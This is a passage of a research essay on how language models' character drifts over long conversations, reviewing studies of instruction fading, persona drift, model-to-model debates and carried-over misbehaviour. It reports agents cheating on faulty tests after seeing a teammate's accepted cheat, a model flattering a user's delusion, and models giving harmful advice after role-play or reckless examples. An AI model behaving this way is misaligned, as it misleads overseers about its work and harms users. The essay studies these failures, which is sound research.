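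The user's disagreement may matter less than the alternative answer that comes with it. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the two in short factual questions and found that the text of the alternative answer accounted for almost all of their combined effect. A person under social pressure would presumably respond to the disagreement too, so this result fits the conditioning view better.

Models can abandon an answer that nobody has disputed. In a typical problem from *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority and the highest score. The user then withdraws B's priority, but B should still win on score. Several models did well when the answer should have changed but worse when it should have stayed the same. They seem to have treated the withdrawal of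 a reason as the withdrawal of the conclusion. Reasoning step by step before answering narrowed the gap for many models. People are better known for the opposite mistake, belief perseverance, in which they keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false.

### After a good deed

If models showed moral licensing, a good act would make the next good act less likely. *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) tested eight small models with public weights by asking them to act as a named person with a good, neutral or bad past. In one case, Alex is mistakenly credited €30 and can return all, half or none of it. The past conduct has no bearing on the decision.

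A good past generally made the good choice more likely, with no sign of licensing. The pattern was statistically significant in five of the models. The largest gap was in Gemma 2 9B, which was 15.4 percentage points more likely to choose well after a good past than after a bad one. Several good deeds usually had a larger effect than one. Bad pasts had less effect, although in Ministral 8B they made the good choice more likely, as if the character were making amends.

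The models' consistency after good acts resembles the foot-in-the-door effect. But in the human experiments that Ferguson and colleagues combined, bad acts had the clearer effect, leading people to do more good. Most of these models reacted more to past good acts, and only Ministral's response to bad ones resembled the human pattern. The simplest explanation for the main result is an inference that a speaker who has behaved well before is likely to do so again. That can't be the whole explanation, because three of the models still shifted their choices when the past acts were someone else's.

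These models read about a character's deeds but did nothing themselves, so the experiment doesn't test the part of licensing that depends on having earned credit. A closer test would let the model do something generous in an earlier turn, without being told to, and then give it an unrelated chance to cheat.

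## Whether the shift grows over many turns and outlasts the conversation

Armstrong measured how one planted word changes the next answer. A long conversation has many such steps, and their effects could die out or add up. A simple model shows what decides between the two. Let x be how far a reply departs from the model's default character, p the push that each user message adds, and r the fraction of the previous reply's departure that carries over into the next:

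x (this reply) = p + r · x (previous reply)

With a push of 1 per turn for ten turns and then none, three invented values of r give very different conversations.

| Carry-over r | Departure after 3 turns | After 10 turns | 3 turns after the pushing stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 21.2 |

In the equation, r represents self-conditioning and p represents pressure from the user. If r is below 1, the departure levels off at p / (1 − r) and fades once the user stops pushing. If r is above 1, the departure keeps growing even without further pushing. We therefore need to separate the two effects to know whether drift grows and whether it lasts. The equation is a simplification, since a model reads all its earlier replies and not only the latest. It also produces no departure without an initial push, which agrees with the earlier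 result that a model weighing its own replies correctly would not drift in one direction on average.

### Instructions that lose their hold

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an early explanation of drift that does not involve self-conditioning. The researchers had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own standing instruction, such as to reply in French or to sound joyful. They wrote 100 instructions that a short program could check, and averaged the results over 200 random pairings. To test one copy without disturbing the conversation, they went back to each round, replaced the other copy's message with a test question, and scored the new reply.

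The tested copy followed its own instruction less and less over the eight rounds. It also gradually adopted the other copy's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

The proposed cause was fading attention to the instruction. Each attention head in a model gives every earlier word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the instruction's share of the weight stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and fell sharply from one reply to the next. If the heads had spread their attention evenly over the growing text, the share would have fallen with every new word, whoever wrote it. So the model's own words seem to have drawn much less attention away from the instruction than the other speaker's words did. But the published measurements cover only one head in 12 conversations, so they are weak evidence for a general account.

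Li and colleagues then artificially raised the instruction's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model followed its instruction better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. Repeating the instruction before user messages also helped, especially in later rounds. Both results fit the explanation that fading attention causes drift, but a stronger instruction could outweigh any competing influence, including the model's own earlier replies. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis and say they have shown only that fading attention and drift occur together.

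This explanation competes with the inference view because it doesn't require the model to infer anything about who is speaking. The instruction to speak French has less influence on its replies as the conversation goes on. Fading by itself should return a model to its default manner, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites later work in which models did revert to their defaults as conversations lengthened. But fading does not explain why LLaMA2 took on its partner's instruction, or why a model drifts when it had no instruction to begin with.

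### Drift without an instruction

Lu and colleagues used their Assistant axis to measure drift, and found it in models that had no standing instruction. To build the axis, they generated 1,200 replies for each role, using five instructions and 240 questions, and averaged the model's internal activity over the replies in which it actually played the role. They did the same for the default Assistant. The axis is the Assistant's average minus the average of the roles, and a later reply's position is how far its activity lies along the axis.

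The position affects what the models do. When the researchers pushed activity away from the Assistant end, the models more readily invented names and human pasts for themselves. Pushing towards that end made them less likely to comply with requests that assigned them a role to draw out harmful advice.

The drift experiment covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each subject, the researchers invented five users with 20 topics each and had another AI play them, producing 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Drift was large in therapy and philosophy but small in coding, and this held for all three models and for each of the three AIs that played the user. Drift was also small in writing.

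The topic of a conversation matters, then, but it can act through the user's messages or through the model's own replies. As noted earlier, the latest user message alone predicted a reply's position well but its change from the previous reply poorly. Neither result shows how much the model's earlier replies matter. For example, assume they have no effect and the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position. Assume also that the effects of consecutive user messages on position correlate at 0.55, since people tend to stay on a topic. The latest message should then explain about 10% of the variation in the change, which matches what Lu and colleagues found.

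So their figures are compatible with no carry-over at all, but they don't establish it. A user who writes "you're still hedging" is reacting to what the model has said, yet the regression attributes the whole effect to the user.

One of their case studies is more direct evidence that a departure can fade. The first message told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who deals in inside information, and the model's position moved far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's background kept it there, but questions from a supposed hobby trader about how to do research moved it back, eventually into the normal range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, the model refused in half of the reruns, although it had complied with the earlier unethical requests. The instruction to play the broker and the broker's replies were still in the context. In the equation, this looks like a carry-over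 well below 1, although it is only one conversation and it began with an explicit role rather than drift.

Other case studies went the opposite way. A simulated user insisted to Qwen that it was more than a pattern matcher, and Qwen went from answering cautiously to telling the user "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The user pressed harder at each step, so a large p would be enough to produce this shift, whatever the value of r.

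Lu and colleagues replayed such conversations with the same user messages while limiting how far the model's activity could move from the Assistant end. The harmful replies largely disappeared, so they depend on the model's internal state and not only on the user's words. But the limit applied at every word, so it changed both the model's earlier replies and its current state. Lifting the limit halfway through a conversation would show whether harmless earlier replies help keep the later ones harmless.

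### Sessions of a thousand turns

Programmers now use coding agents in sessions much longer than fifteen turns. *ContextEcho* draws on 57 real sessions, the longest with 2,484 user turns. The researchers copied the context at various points in a session, added an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model likes best, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. A model would typically say that it has no preferences after the filler, but might simply name Python after real work.

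A judge model scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. On one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text than after the filler. This result and Lu and colleagues' finding of little drift in coding can both be true, because they measured replies about the code itself, while *ContextEcho* measured answers to personal questions. A model can change its manner on those questions without changing its coding replies. Naming a favourite language is also a milder departure from the assistant character than encouraging a delusion.

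The gap was often present at the earliest snapshot and did not grow steadily afterwards, a pattern that a constant push with a small carry-over would produce. But the evidence is weaker than the length of the session suggests. The filler was as long as the real text, about 30,000 characters, so each snapshot probably held only part of the session. If so, a model read no more at the last snapshot than at the first, and we shouldn't expect its answers to show the cumulative effect of a thousand turns.

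Shuffled text from the session had about the same effect as the session in order, and so did text from unrelated sessions. Commitment to particular earlier choices can't easily explain this. Most of the 23 models were also reading another model's work, because the session came from Claude Code. The simplest explanation is that models respond differently to a context full of real programming work than to one full of filler. A model could also be inferring what kind of speaker it is, since programmers do have favourite languages, but it would be inferring this from the kind of text rather than from its own record.

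The change was also easy to undo. The researchers inserted two short user messages, one reminding the model of its identity and one showing the expected form of answer, each with a scripted acknowledgement. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they tried, and the effect showed no sign of fading in the stretches of conversation they tested. Results with placebo messages suggested that the reminder's content may not have been essential and that interrupting the conversation accounted for some of the effect.

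### Conversations without a human

When two models talk to each other, each one's replies become the other's user messages, so a small influence can recur at every turn. Ko and Geiping ran debates between copies of the same model and found that each model's debates ended in a characteristic way. The ending was similar even when neither copy had a side to defend, so the assigned roles don't explain it.

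Ko and Geiping then paired different models. The final replies of two partners were on average 23.6% closer together than the final replies from their separate debates with copies of themselves. If self-conditioning dominated, each model should have ended up in its usual region whoever its partner was. Measured along the line from a model's own usual ending to its partner's, Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way and GPT-4.1 nano about 67%.

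Those two percentages are probably too high. A model's final reply varies from run to run, and the calculation uses one such reply as the starting point for both the movement and the line along which that movement is measured. The model would therefore seem to move somewhat toward its partner even if the partner had no influence. This problem does not affect the 23.6% figure.

Models also picked up their partners' conversational style. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and other models did so more when they talked to it. Opinions did not all change in the same way. Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive throughout, while several models softened their position, whichever side they were on. GPT models that had to oppose a proposal came to support it more as the debate went on, which is the opposite of the self-persuasion that Janis and King found in people. These models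 were also reading a partner's arguments for the proposal, which seem to have influenced them more than their own arguments did.

When the models were not assigned a side, each settled at its own level of support and did not become steadily more extreme. This is evidence against a carry-over above 1, at least for opinions in debates of this length. The conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 that ended in gratitude and symbols are closer to runaway growth, but even they reached a recognisable state.

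### Beliefs, actions and other traits

Drift would be a bigger concern if one shift brought others with it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* compares what models say with what they do. In the study, pairs of models from different companies debated moral dilemmas and safety questions, chosen because models often disagree about them. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated belief in 54.7% of cases. The behavioural measure was a task in which picking one tool or action over another implied a position, and GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases.

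When one model only tried to persuade the other, most of the change in stated belief came in the early rounds, while the change in behaviour kept growing up to the tenth. So a shift can spread from words to actions with a delay, a little like the way a declared position can bind people's later conduct. But the persuader argued in every round, so continued persuasion explains the growth just as well as carry-over from stated belief does. Nobody stopped the persuasion halfway to see whether behaviour kept changing.

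The same researchers had models read political books and then answer survey questions. For conservative books, the shift generally grew as the reading went from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. Grok 4's shift after conservative reading stayed at 90% even when the researchers hid the 200 sentences closest to each survey topic. The general slant of a text apparently caused the shift, even on topics the text barely discussed. The models had written none of these books, so the shift spread to those topics without the models being influenced by their own earlier output.

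Of the three views, inference about the speaker best predicts that the shift will spread to unrelated traits. In 2025, Nikita Afonin and colleagues reported that putting examples of bad answers from one narrow area in the context led models to misbehave on unrelated questions, with no change to their weights. They explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling models to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

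In the retest by Liu and colleagues, the effect of eight examples of reckless financial advice spread beyond finance to Gemini 3.1 Pro's general character. The model answered badly on 28.6% of questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, medicine or the law, compared with 1.1% when the same advice appeared as documents. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, it recommended cutting off the person's existing social support.

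However, the effect of the reckless financial advice did not keep growing with more examples. It was greatest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts, because Gemini refused more often. The inference formula would suggest that more examples have more effect, since each one adds evidence about the speaker. As we saw, the advice also hardly spread when it appeared in the assistant's earlier turns without an invitation to continue. Long conversations usually contain no such invitation, so these experiments give little reason to expect one bad reply to corrupt everything after it.

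Cheating carries over more readily. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The rules required the agents to report the faulty test and forbade code written to fool it. Some agents could read a record in which a teammate's cheat was marked as accepted, while the others had an empty record. All of them then got a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others.

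This is the clearest case of an act in one task being followed by a similar act in the next, but the agent's own cheating may not be the cause. The context also contained the teammate's code and the word "accepted", which agents often cited as a reason to copy. In a further experiment, Vaid presented an identical accepted cheat as either the agent's own earlier attempt or a teammate's. It was repeated by 72 of 84 agents when presented as their own and by all 84 when presented as a teammate's. If consistency with their own acts were the cause, agents should have repeated the cheat more often when it was presented as their own.

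The spread was also narrow, because the second problem was the same kind as the first. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, cheating rose to 30% on the first problem, yet none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The design differed in other ways too, so the missing label may not be the reason.

### What lasts when the conversation ends

In people, the effects of a small favour or a false survey answer can last a week or more. A change in self-image is supposed to explain the foot-in-the-door effect, but nobody has detected that change a day or more later.

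A model's shift ends with the context. Chatting doesn't change the weights, so a new conversation with an empty context starts from the default character, even one second later. But if a user returns to the same conversation after a month and the software sends the same transcript, the shift is the same as when they left. During that month, a person would meet other requests and do other things, and the equivalent for a model is more text. A fair comparison would therefore put many unrelated turns between the small request and the large one, then measure how much compliance remains.

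People and models also differ in whether the old attitude remains available. Bem and McConnell's students, who had changed their minds after writing an essay, recalled their earlier opinion as close to the new one. A person who misremembers in this way has no memory that contradicts the new attitude and no reason to return to the old one. But if a model calls a policy unfair at turn 2 and defends it at turn 20, both statements are still in its context when it writes turn 22.

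If a model infers its character from the transcript, that surviving statement is evidence for the original character and should slow the drift. Conditioning on text leads to the same prediction, unless recent text has much more influence. If the model is pulled towards consistency, the outcome is uncertain, because it could remove the conflict by returning to the old position or by explaining that position away. The outcome was similarly uncertain when Ross and Shulman reminded students of their earlier opinions.

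Compaction, in which software summarises early turns when a session outgrows the context, can remove this advantage. A summary written after the model has drifted might describe the earlier turns in light of the later ones, much as the students' memories did. In *ContextEcho*, 42 of the 57 sessions contained at least one compaction. These compactions neither reliably reset the drift nor made it worse, which isn't surprising, since the drift didn't depend on the details of a particular session.

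Deliberate summaries might be more useful. Huang and colleagues found that replacing all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved the quality of its answers while shrinking the context to about an eighth of its size. A one-sentence summary keeps the facts of a reply but drops most of its manner. If self-conditioning causes much of the drift in manner, summaries should reduce the drift with little loss in answer quality. If users cause the drift, summaries should make little difference.

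A shift can outlast a conversation only through something that a later model reads or trains on, such as the notes many assistants now keep about past conversations. The closest experiment is another of Vaid's, in which a fresh agent took over the second programming problem with only the first agent's notes. It cheated in 39% of cases if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and in 32% if not. That gap is seven points, compared with 38 within one conversation. With 168 agents in each group, a seven-point gap could be due to chance, but the true gap could also be as large as 17. So the notes carried little or perhaps none of the tendency. Notes that describe how the assistant behaves, rather than the state of the work, might carry more.

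Drift would last longer if it entered the training data. If developers trained a model on transcripts in which the character had drifted, the weights would change and every later conversation would start from the altered default. The models that grew malicious after training on insecure code show that training can affect far more than the trained behaviour. Whether this happens with ordinary drift is unknown, and Vaid describes the lasting effect of cheats that enter a shared memory or a training set as an open problem. Even then, the process would only loosely resemble what happens in people, because the model would be learning from text that an earlier model wrote, whereas someone who signs a petition is changed by their own act.

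### Changing only the model's side

Most of the evidence so far doesn't separate the user's influence on the model from the influence of its own earlier replies. The test suggested for the basil conversation would separate them, because it changes only the model's replies. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on task performance. Users revealed a task, such as a coding or arithmetic problem, piece by piece over several turns. The researchers then replayed the same user messages to five models, with each earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged".

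Replacing each of the model's own replies with a single word raised the final score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 2,973 conversations. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when the word was repeated to match the length of the original reply, so the gain did not come from shortening the context.

Although the average effect was small, a few replies mattered a lot. The researchers took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of these conversations at least one improved the result. Some of that is luck, since retrying failed conversations several times will produce some improvements by chance. For one model, Qwen3-14B, they therefore also reran conversations without any edit, and the edited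 versions still did better on average.

These are scores on tasks, and a wrong assumption in an early reply can spoil a calculation without any change of character. To study character, the method needs some adjustments. "Acknowledged" would be a poor replacement, because a model that has answered five messages with one word has a very distinctive manner. It would be better to have the same model rewrite each drifted reply in its default manner while keeping the information, and to have a judge who can't see the history score the final replies for the trait in question, such as sarcasm. The direct effect of the model's own words is

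average score (same user messages, original replies) − average score (same user messages, plain replies)

A difference near zero would mean the user caused the drift. An unedited rerun is still needed, because a conversation chosen for its drift will usually show less of it the second time.

Holding the user's messages fixed leaves out how the model's replies affect it indirectly, through the user's reactions. A second version would have simulated users write new responses to the plain replies. If the drift then shrinks much more than it did with fixed messages, most of the growth comes from the exchange between user and model rather than from the model reading its own earlier replies.

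The same design can measure the carry-over. The researcher would edit one early reply, let the model write all its later replies to the recorded user messages, and compare every turn with the unedited version. If the difference halves from each reply to the next, r is about 0.5, and drift will stop soon after its cause does. If the difference stays the same or widens, that would be the first good evidence that drift in a model's character can persist or grow without a continuing cause. Some of the reruns could credit the early reply to another assistant, which would show whether the carry-over depends only on the words or also on who is said to have written them.
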